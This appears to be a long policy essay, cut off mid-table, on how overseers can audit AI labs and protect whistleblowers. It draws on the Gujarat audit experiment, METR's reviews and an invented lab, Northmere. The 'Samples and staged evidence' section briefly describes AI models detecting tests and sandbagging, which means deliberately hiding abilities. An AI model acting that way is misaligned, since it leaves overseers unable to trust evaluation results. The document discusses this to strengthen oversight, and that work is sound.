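Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the plant and the regulator. The regulator certified auditors and could disqualify any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

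Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
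2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

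The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old rules, to find out how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The problem was worst for particles in boiler smoke, where auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

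Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish, accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, that its benefits were worth $7,300 per plant.

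The experiment tested the four changes together, so it doesn't show that changing who pays would have been enough. Without repeat visits, a higher fee might have paid dishonest auditors more without changing what they reported. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Some false reporting also continued under the new rules, with 39% of auditors' particle readings still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

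### From factories to AI labs

The basic incentive is the same at an AI lab, which can also replace an auditor it dislikes. But the Gujarat system relied on several things that overseers of labs may not have.

The Gujarat approach relies on facts that two people can measure separately, so it suits audits of finances and governance better than broad judgements about purpose. A second auditor can easily recheck whether a file reached a director on a certain day, or what a licence cost, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether the licence served the mission.

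Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for organisations that specialise in evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. If only two or three teams can do a job, assigning one at random achieves little. Learning how a lab works takes time, so an auditor might need to stay for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex businesses.

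AI evaluators depend on labs for access as well as money. An evaluator who takes no payment may still soften a finding to get access to the next model. A central fund would not solve this unless the overseer also had a right of access that the lab could not withdraw when it disliked a report. A lab also has less reason to respond to an audit if the overseer who receives it has no power to act on it. The plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity.

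California's agreement with OpenAI resembles the Gujarat model in one respect, because the nonprofit pays for experts whom the attorney general's office chooses. Anthropic still selects the outside reviewers of its risk reports, but it says its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the selection since April 2026. This arrangement is weaker because the Trust can choose only among reviewers the company proposes.

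An overseer commissioning an audit could choose the auditor, fix the fee in advance and pay a second team to repeat a fifth of the checks. The lead auditor should own no shares in the lab. Brundage and colleagues make the same recommendation but leave open who should pay. They mention insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry as possibilities.

### How much access to buy

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. At higher levels, auditors need more access and rely less on the company's word.

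| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Can query several versions of a model and read a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
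| 3: high | Years | Every model, and any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

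An overseer can mix these levels. Decision records and staff interviews matter more for detecting mission drift than a model's inner workings, so deep access to the company's files and shallow access to its models may be the best value. Deep technical access can also help. In 2026, outside researchers with such access found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company then addressed them.

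If a lab refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already allow. Grossman's argument about silent sellers applies well here, because an auditor who asked for a particular file and did not get it knows what is missing.

### Samples and staged evidence

An auditor can rarely read everything, so somebody has to choose a sample. Suppose a lab made 1,000 decisions last year that required a safety review, and skipped the review for 50 of them. If the auditor picks 60 decisions at random, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one skipped review, whereas 60 decisions picked by management may well include none.

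Random sampling is good at detecting repeated lapses but will probably miss a single one. If the lab skipped only one review, the same sample would have a 6% chance of including it. An auditor should therefore sample routine decisions but check every large transaction, such as an exclusive licence or a transfer of staff.

Companies can also prepare for an inspection. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming, even under the new rules, and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. The colleges' repeat visits were unannounced, which made them harder to prepare for. A lab could give an auditor a version of a model with stronger safeguards than the one its customers use. An auditor should confirm that the two versions match, and run the tests where the company cannot watch them and prepare for the next round.

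An AI model may recognise signs that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A pass may therefore be little better evidence than management's reassurances. More realistic tests and access to the model's inner workings can help, but neither guarantees an accurate result. It is useful to compare test results with records of how the model behaved in real use. Audits of finances and board papers avoid the problem because they don't rely on testing the model.

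### The right to publish

Confidentiality terms can keep an auditor's findings from the people who need them. The recent work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows how these terms can vary.

In 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. According to Anthropic (2025), the company withheld some passages from the public for security or commercial reasons, but let METR read them and asked whether withholding them was appropriate. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at their level 1.

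METR's next reviews covered Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on sabotage "generally clearly represented". METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five people initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

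METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also noted that the most sceptical answer available was a chance below 50%, which could mean 1% or 49%. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's record over months of public use. So Anthropic's conclusion was right, but its report did not give readers enough reason to believe it. An overseer without METR's access to the survey could not have discovered the missing answer.

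Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a whole review.

METR had better terms for a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that began in February 2026. According to METR (2026), each company received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR published, but none had editorial control. The public version, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), says it omits nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Every overseer should ask for a statement like this, which takes little effort to provide.

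Publication matters less if the overseer receives the full report. A board or trust should get it directly from the auditor, at the same time as management. Otherwise the executives whose claims the auditor checked will decide how to summarise the results.

### What happens after the report

An audit describes a lab on particular dates, so its conclusions can soon be outdated. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed 133 million conversations with contractors that had run without its bioweapon filters. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An accurate audit completed just before the gap opened could have left an overseer falsely confident for most of a year.

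The contract should specify which changes would mean the conclusions no longer apply. It should also set a deadline for management to answer each finding and include payment for the auditor to come back and check. METR did something similar with the survey. Because Anthropic was expected to correct its account of the missing answer, METR published one review of the original report and another that allowed for the correction, which let readers see both the error and the response.

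Anthropic helps decide when it needs an outside review. Its policy requires one only when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers its report "significantly redacted", according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so for the August report.

The trustees may have been satisfied with their regular briefings, and the power was only a few months old. But asking for an audit can look like an accusation, so part-time trustees have a reason to put it off. If an outside review happened every year unless the Trust cancelled it, the trustees could have one without appearing to distrust anybody.

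### Public ratings

An overseer who cannot commission an audit can still consult public ratings. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Anthropic also received the highest grade for governance and accountability, a B, while four companies failed that category.

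The index can detect changes that a compliance audit would miss, because its reviewers remember earlier promises. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development. They also found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

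But the panel worked mostly from what companies chose to reveal, and its grades are averages of expert opinion. The eWeek article *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs. Overseers therefore have good reason to commission an audit when a lab's grade falls, and little reason to skip one because the grade is high.

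### Security and cost

Labs have reasonable objections to letting auditors in. Thieves could target each additional person who has access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. At least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. Labs may also worry that an auditor who works for several of them will carry ideas from one to another.

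These are good arguments for controlling access, but companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and outside security testers. An auditor can work at the lab's offices on a monitored computer, and a lab can divide the work so that no one person sees everything. Researchers have also tested systems that let an evaluator run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, though only on small models that were not in commercial use. More importantly, an auditor does not need a model's weights to find out whether directors received a report or what the nonprofit was paid for its technology, so security is a weak reason to refuse an audit of governance or finances.

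An auditor's fee is small for a large lab. A $1 million audit would have been about 0.015% of the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024. Senior engineers' time and any delay to a release may cost much more than the fee, and a small developer might struggle to pay even the fee. Careful labs could also fall behind if their competitors refuse audits. These are reasons to require audits of all the leading labs and exempt small ones. Until such a requirement exists, an overseer could begin with a short governance audit, which would take up little of the engineers' time.

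### A question with a yes-or-no answer

An auditor asked whether OpenAI is still faithful to its mission can only offer an opinion. A better question names the people, the document, the period and the deadline, so that two auditors with the same records would give the same answer. Suppose the Foundation's safety committee had told management that it wanted to see the final safety test results five working days before any release. The overseer could then ask:

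> For every model that OpenAI released to customers in 2026, did each member of the Safety and Security Committee receive the final safety test results at least five working days before the release?

The auditor would compile a list of models from public announcements and the company's deployment records, then compare the release dates with records of what each member received and when. One late report would make the answer "no", and the auditor would name the model and say how late the report was. If management had assured the Foundation that the committee was fully informed, the Foundation could check that claim against the auditor's answer. A "yes" would not prove that the members had read the results or that releasing the models was wise.

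## Opening protected channels for employees

An auditor can answer only the questions an overseer thinks to ask, and a lab's employees often know which questions need asking. When OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, the team's researchers were well placed to notice how much they received. Employees also see changes too small to appear in a board paper, such as a safety review that used to take two weeks and now takes two days.

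### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The best-known evidence on what insiders reveal comes from research on fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied who exposed each of the reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In an earlier version (2007), they credited employees with 19% of the cases, industry regulators with 16%, the media and auditors with 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with 6%. A later version put the employees' share at 17% of 216 cases, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010).

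Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but fewer than one in five. The sample also leaves out every fraud that nobody exposed, including those that employees noticed but didn't report. Mission drift may be harder to report than fraud, because an employee who sees a colleague move from safety research to product work may not know that something is wrong, as they would if they found forged accounts.

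Paying whistleblowers seems to help. People who expose fraud against the US government can earn a reward, and Dyck and colleagues found that such incentives affected detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They recommend that an AI whistleblower programme pay rewards, accept anonymous reports, protect and advise whistleblowers, and have enough staff. But all 30 came forward, so their cases are weaker evidence about what would have persuaded people who stayed silent.

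Whistleblower rewards are difficult to adapt to mission drift. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their tips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), but a lawful change of direction leads to no fine. An overseer could instead set aside money for an employee's legal advice and lost earnings, which would cover part of the cost of speaking up without paying people to find fault.

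### Why employees stay silent

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it, if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

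That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. OpenAI answered that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and safety leaders (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). In July an anonymous complaint asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally kept staff from talking to regulators (Luskin, 2024).

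OpenAI has since dropped the exit terms. It still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The practice continues elsewhere in the industry. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Even without such an agreement, an employee may worry about their career. Few companies build the most advanced models, so a researcher who angers one has few other employers to choose from. Many employees will also be unsure whether the mission has changed, because they hear the same reassurances as the board.

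### The firings of October 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

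The researchers gave their own accounts. Korbak was a point of contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning understandable, and the three said he removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other whistleblower advocates add that OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on outside evaluation two days before the firings.

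OpenAI may have had good grounds for the firings. An employee who gives an evaluator more than the contract allows has broken a promise to colleagues, even if the motive was good. The three cases also differ enough that one firing could be fair and another unfair, and someone independent would have to read the messages to find out. Either way, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators, as the three researchers warned in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

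An overseer who commissions an audit can use the contract to help protect employees who speak to the auditor. The contract should name the employees who may do so, list what they may share, and require the lab to tell the overseer before it disciplines any of them over those conversations.

### What the law protects

Two sets of rules now protect some people who report dangers at AI companies. A third is still a bill in the US Congress.

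| Law | Who it covers | Which reports | To whom | Remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | A lawsuit; the court can award attorney's fees |
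| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, board members and others | Breaches of the AI Act, since 2 August 2026 | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Set by national law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI employees; a later version adds contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security; violations of law | Congress, the Justice Department or a superior | Reinstatement and double back pay |

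SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a risk is "catastrophic" only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a covered employee unprecedented. Earlier drafts of the bill covered far more people, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Drift towards profit often shows up first in contracts and budgets, but an accountant who notices that a lab has sold its technology too cheaply would not be a covered employee.

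Employees outside the definition can still use California's older protections for anyone who reports a violation of law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that these apply when a company fails to comply with SB 53. They depend on an employment contract under Californian law. SB 53 also forbids contracts that would stop covered employees from making protected reports and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel.

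The EU covers many more kinds of people. Its AI Office's encrypted reporting tool accepts reports in any official EU language and lets the office reply without exposing the sender. The office aims to tell the sender what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An employee in San Francisco could send a report, but might find it hard to use a European country's law against an American employer.

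The US bill's main advantage is that it would protect warnings about dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. They cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of the present gap, because it is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who warned the government about it beforehand.

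### When the drift is lawful

None of these laws fully covers mission drift. A lab can halve its safety team, sign an exclusive licence or stop publishing research without breaking the law or endangering anyone in particular. An employee who reports such a change may have no protection.

Two departures suggest how hard such concerns are to report. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports the researcher's accusation and OpenAI's denial, in which the company said it had expanded its economic research. Even if the accusation was correct, a company can usually choose what it publishes. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes resigning after concluding that the restrictions in a Google contract were even weaker than OpenAI's. The essay warns that readers cannot verify its descriptions of private conversations and should "weight them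 accordingly". An overseer with access to the contract could have checked the main point before the employee left.

Some drift breaks the law, and an employee is safer if they can report it as a legal violation. Under SB 53, for instance, an employee who can show that management misled the public about following its safety framework is better protected than one who can show only that the lab weakened the framework. At OpenAI, misuse of the nonprofit's assets could violate charity law. After Anthropic lists its shares, a false statement to investors could violate securities law. But the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law that created the SEC's reward programme, would not protect an employee who reported the statement only to managers.

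Employees' legal protection also depends on whom they tell. SB 53's list of recipients does not mention donors, outside evaluators or the trustees of a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. An Anthropic employee who takes a concern to the trustees could therefore be less protected than one who takes it to California's attorney general.

Overseers do not have to wait for legislators to fix this. They can ask the lab to add a clause to its employment contracts and exit agreements, tied to the indicators of drift that the two sides have already agreed:

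> An employee may give the trustees any information reasonably needed to show a change in the matters listed in Schedule A, even if the change is lawful. The company will not treat this as a breach of confidentiality, or reduce the employee's pay, equity or duties because of it.

The clause has to be in a contract. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable rights unless it explicitly says so, and that standard American employment terms usually let management dismiss people anyway.

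### What the labs' policies offer

| Company | Published policy | Who receives reports | Main gap for detecting drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Covers misconduct and AI safety | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal or an anonymous line | No review process for concerns about the mission |
| Anthropic | Covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | The officer responsible for that policy | Other departures from the mission are outside its scope |
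| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | None by January 2026 | Not public | Outsiders cannot assess it |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | None by July 2026 | No clear channel | Employees may not know whom to tell |

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the most detailed. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, check for conflicts of interest, investigate, and send an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, the Compliance team instead consults experts to find out whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and may pass the matter to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline.

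That is reasonable for a technical disagreement, which an investigator could not settle by interviewing witnesses. But it is a poor way to learn whether management has drifted, since company employees decide whether the board hears about it. Compliance could also close the matter by concluding that the appropriate people had made a business decision.

OpenAI encourages staff to speak up about decisions that affect its "ability to carry out our mission", but its reporting policy defines a good-faith report as one about misconduct or AI safety. A concern about the mission is neither. Under that definition, an employee who objected in 2019 to moving the nonprofit's staff into the for-profit would have struggled to show that the objection qualified.

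Outside reports have a similar limit. OpenAI tells employees they can always go to an outside authority without warning the company, but it defines these authorities as government bodies. It lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so an employee who contacted a donor or an evaluator could be investigated.

AIWI found that OpenAI had fully or partly adopted eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received them. The policy still offers no appeal and no direct route to the safety committee. It also does not mention some of SB 53's requirements, such as monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things anyway, but its staff cannot tell that from the policy.

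One advantage of Anthropic's narrower policy is that research partners and evaluation organisations seem to be able to use it. Their staff have less to lose than employees with equity. But sending a report to the officer who runs the scaling policy may mean asking that person to investigate their own work.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies it assessed a zero for independent certification of their reporting systems, so none can point to independent proof that its channel works. On protection for people who report broken safety commitments, three companies scored ten and five scored zero. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

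### A channel that bypasses management

An overseer can set up a separate channel that management neither runs nor reads. Suppose an engineer learns that a safety team is getting half the computing power the lab promised it. The channel could work like this:

1. The engineer contacts an outside firm that the overseer has hired and can dismiss. A lawyer paid by the overseer, who represents the engineer and not the lab, first explains which laws apply.
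2. The firm gives the engineer a code for exchanging messages, so it can ask questions without learning a name. It also removes details that would identify the sender, such as the date of a small meeting.
3. Within two working days, the firm compares the report with the agreed list of indicators. It sends anything that matches to the overseer's chosen director or trustee, and keeps a record of what it did not send and why.
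4. An investigator who does not answer to the accused managers asks for the computing records of several teams at once, so that the request does not reveal who complained.
5. The engineer hears within 30 days what the investigator has checked and what remains open. If the engineer disagrees with the result, a second person reviews the file.
6. If the overseer knows who the engineer is, it compares the engineer's pay, duties and promotion with those of similar colleagues after six months and again after a year.

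OpenAI's equivalent check for retaliation comes 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, and only for certain types of concern. It may catch a sudden dismissal but could miss retaliation at the next annual review. An overseer cannot check for retaliation against someone who stays anonymous, so the firm should explain this tradeoff at the start.

Anonymity is hardest to protect in a small team, where perhaps only three people know a given fact. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which is about enforcing treaties between countries, proposes that all employees visit the verifier for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower does not stand out. This would be impractical at a company with 100,000 staff. Limiting the visits to relevant employees would be easier, but a dishonest company could lie about who they are. A board could pick 20 people from the full staff list each quarter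 and give each of them the same half-hour interview.

### Secrets, false reports and silence

Labs have good reasons to worry about such a channel. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, and argues that confidentiality is more necessary because its technology is important to national security. OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have cited trade secrets when lobbying against laws with whistleblower protections, though Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025.

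Employees can report most evidence of drift without revealing technical secrets. The engineer can report that a team received half its computing power without describing what it was training. The channel's rules should forbid sending model weights or working attack code, and an expert can visit the lab to inspect anything too sensitive to send. The outside firm must also protect its files, because a leak would hurt both the lab and the employees who used the channel.

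Some reports will be wrong, and some people will file them for selfish reasons, such as winning a budget dispute or damaging a rival. But an employee angry about a missed promotion may still be right about a contract, so an overseer should ask what document would confirm the report before asking about the sender's motives. Managers should have a chance to answer a specific allegation before anyone acts on it. Protection should cover honest mistakes but not deliberate lies, which is also OpenAI's rule.

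A channel can do the most harm when nobody uses it and the overseer takes the silence as a good sign. Suppose ten employees at a drifting lab know about the drift, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that all ten say nothing is then 60%. If the channel at a lab that hasn't drifted is silent 95% of the time, silence lowers an overseer's estimate of drift from 20% to only about 14%. If each employee had a 30% chance of reporting, silence would lower the estimate to below 1%. If fear reduced that chance to 1%, silence would lower the estimate to only about 19%.

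These numbers are illustrative, and real employees do not decide independently, since three firings can silence a whole department in a week. An overseer therefore needs to know how willing staff are to speak before concluding anything from a lack of reports. A yearly anonymous survey, run by the overseer rather than management, could ask whether people had seen something serious and whether they had reported it. The overseer can also count minor queries. A channel that gets 40 small questions a year and no serious reports is at least in use, but if it gets nothing at all, staff may not trust it.

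## Acting after a warning sign and a reassurance

Northmere, an invented AI lab, is a California company controlled by a nonprofit. A charitable foundation gave the nonprofit $30 million on the written condition that it would share its research with everyone. On 1 March 2026, a Northmere employee emails the foundation to say that the lab has given an investor exclusive rights to a model built with that money. The foundation calls Northmere's chief executive, who says the mission is as strong as ever. The time limit for the foundation to sue may already have started running.

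### Record the date and the facts

The foundation should write down what arrived, when, who sent it and what remains unknown. A useful entry would be "Employee says investor has exclusive licence to the model. No copy seen. Price and length unknown." Guesses about motives belong in a separate message to the foundation's lawyer, which an opponent usually can't obtain. An entry like "they have stolen the charity" could do the same damage as Musk's post about Microsoft, because it would suggest that the foundation was sure and did nothing, though writing nothing is no safer.

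Phone calls need a record too. The SEC's February 2026 enforcement manual advises senior officials to document important conversations with outsiders about an investigation. The foundation can also email the chief executive the same day to confirm what she said, which gives her a chance to correct it.

The next entry lists the filing deadlines. Like Musk, the foundation might have a charitable trust claim with a three-year limit and an unjust enrichment claim with a two-year limit. If it counts both limits from the warning, the latest safe filing dates are 1 March 2029 for the trust claim and 1 March 2028 for the unjust enrichment claim. A court might pick a later start, but the foundation shouldn't rely on that.

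A court might also pick an earlier warning sign, so somebody should search old emails and news reports for any the foundation missed. If a newspaper described the licence on 1 June 2025, both dates would fall nine months earlier. SEC staff have to log the limitation date when they open an inquiry and update it as the case develops. A small foundation needs to do this even more, because the only person who remembers the date may leave.

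### Ask one question and request one document

"Are you still committed to openness?" invites another reassurance. The foundation could ask instead:

> Has Northmere, or any company it controls, given anyone exclusive rights to a model developed with the nonprofit's money? If so, who holds those rights, which model do they cover, and when do they end?

If the question left out "or any company it controls", Northmere could truthfully answer no even if a subsidiary had signed the licence. But a question with too many parts would let management answer the easy ones and skip the hard one.

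The chief executive may answer fastest, but the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, will probably be more careful about the facts. The chair of the nonprofit's board may not know about the licence, and the foundation would want to find that out too. It could write to the general counsel and copy the chair.

The same letter should request the document that would settle the question, which is the signed licence with all its amendments and side letters. If only a few people know about the licence, asking for it by name could expose the employee. Asking for every licence signed in the past year would take longer but protect the employee better. If Northmere won't release a full copy, the foundation could accept a redacted one or send its lawyer to read the original at the lab's offices. A summary signed by a company officer is a weaker substitute, but it at least commits a named person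 to particular facts.

The foundation could also send Northmere a letter asking it to preserve its messages about the licence. The SEC's manual recommends considering such letters early, covering messaging apps and personal phones, and asking for a written acknowledgment. Musk's case would have been much weaker without Brockman's notes. But a preservation letter sounds like the start of a lawsuit, and SEC staff may hold one back if it could prompt a fraudster to move money. If Northmere has answered honestly in the past, the foundation could wait for its first reply before deciding whether to send the letter.

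Two weeks is long enough to find one contract, though counting every delayed release over three years might take six weeks. The foundation writes on 3 March, asks for an answer by 17 March, and says it will otherwise go to the nonprofit's full board. It should grant one extension for a good reason and be wary of a second. SEC staff have instructions to refuse extensions to defence lawyers who abuse requests for them. An overseer can also make a deadline useless by saying nothing when it passes, as Florrie Miller's lawyers did with Bechtel.

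### Reading the reply

The most useful reply to an overseer answers the question and includes the evidence. Altman came close in August 2018, when he sent Musk the draft term sheet for OpenAI's for-profit company. Musk should then have asked how much investors could receive before the nonprofit got a share, which was the most important number, but he did not reply. Overseers can easily feel reassured by receiving a document before they have read it.

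Other replies answer a question the overseer didn't ask. When Musk asked in September 2017 what OpenAI would do, Altman replied by saying how he felt. A good next question would have been "Will you agree in writing to give donors 60 days' notice before creating a for-profit affiliate?" One such reply may be innocent, since busy people misread emails. The overseer should repeat the question word for word and say that it hasn't been answered.

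Managers may also answer with a promise. In January 2018, according to *Musk v. Altman*, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". Nobody could have checked that promise at the time, and a promise to "try" is very hard to break. Musk could have asked what would make OpenAI stop trying, who would decide, and how much warning donors would get. A promise can still have legal value, because California law treats a promise the speaker never intended to keep as possible fraud.

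Managers sometimes refuse to share a document on security grounds. Suppose Northmere's general counsel says the licence would reveal how the model works. That could be true of a technical appendix, but it is unlikely to be true of the licence's end date. The foundation should ask which passages are sensitive and which outsider could read them, as METR did for Anthropic in 2025. If a lab rejects every outside reader, the overseer should treat the claim as unchecked.

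Northmere first replies that no investor controls its models, which does not answer the question. After a reminder, its general counsel writes that all licences are confidential.

### Check with someone else

The foundation now needs a source that Northmere's managers don't control, which rules out a journalist who got the answer from Northmere's chief executive. Public records are the best place to start because searching them costs little and alerts nobody. The investor would know the terms, and may have had to file the contract if its shares are publicly traded. But contacting the investor could damage a harmless deal, and a former employee who helps could be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

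Suppose the investor is a private company and the public records contain nothing useful. After reading the employee's email, the foundation put the chance of drift at 20%. The reassurance lowered its estimate only to 18.5%. Companies often keep licences confidential, so the general counsel's refusal hardly changes that figure. The foundation's gift agreement lets it commission an audit, which would cost $2 million.

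### Whether an audit is worth the money

An audit's expected benefit is the chance of drift, multiplied by the chance that the audit finds it, multiplied by what the overseer gains from finding it in time. Suppose the audit would detect drift 70% of the time, and the nonprofit could recover $50 million by acting before the deadline:

0.185 × 0.70 × $50 million = $6.475 million

That is about $4.5 million more than the audit costs. The audit breaks even when the chance of drift is $2 million ÷ (0.70 × $50 million), or 5.7%, so it can be worth paying for even if the foundation thinks there is less than a one-in-ten chance that Northmere has drifted.

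The next table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost | Break-even chance of drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
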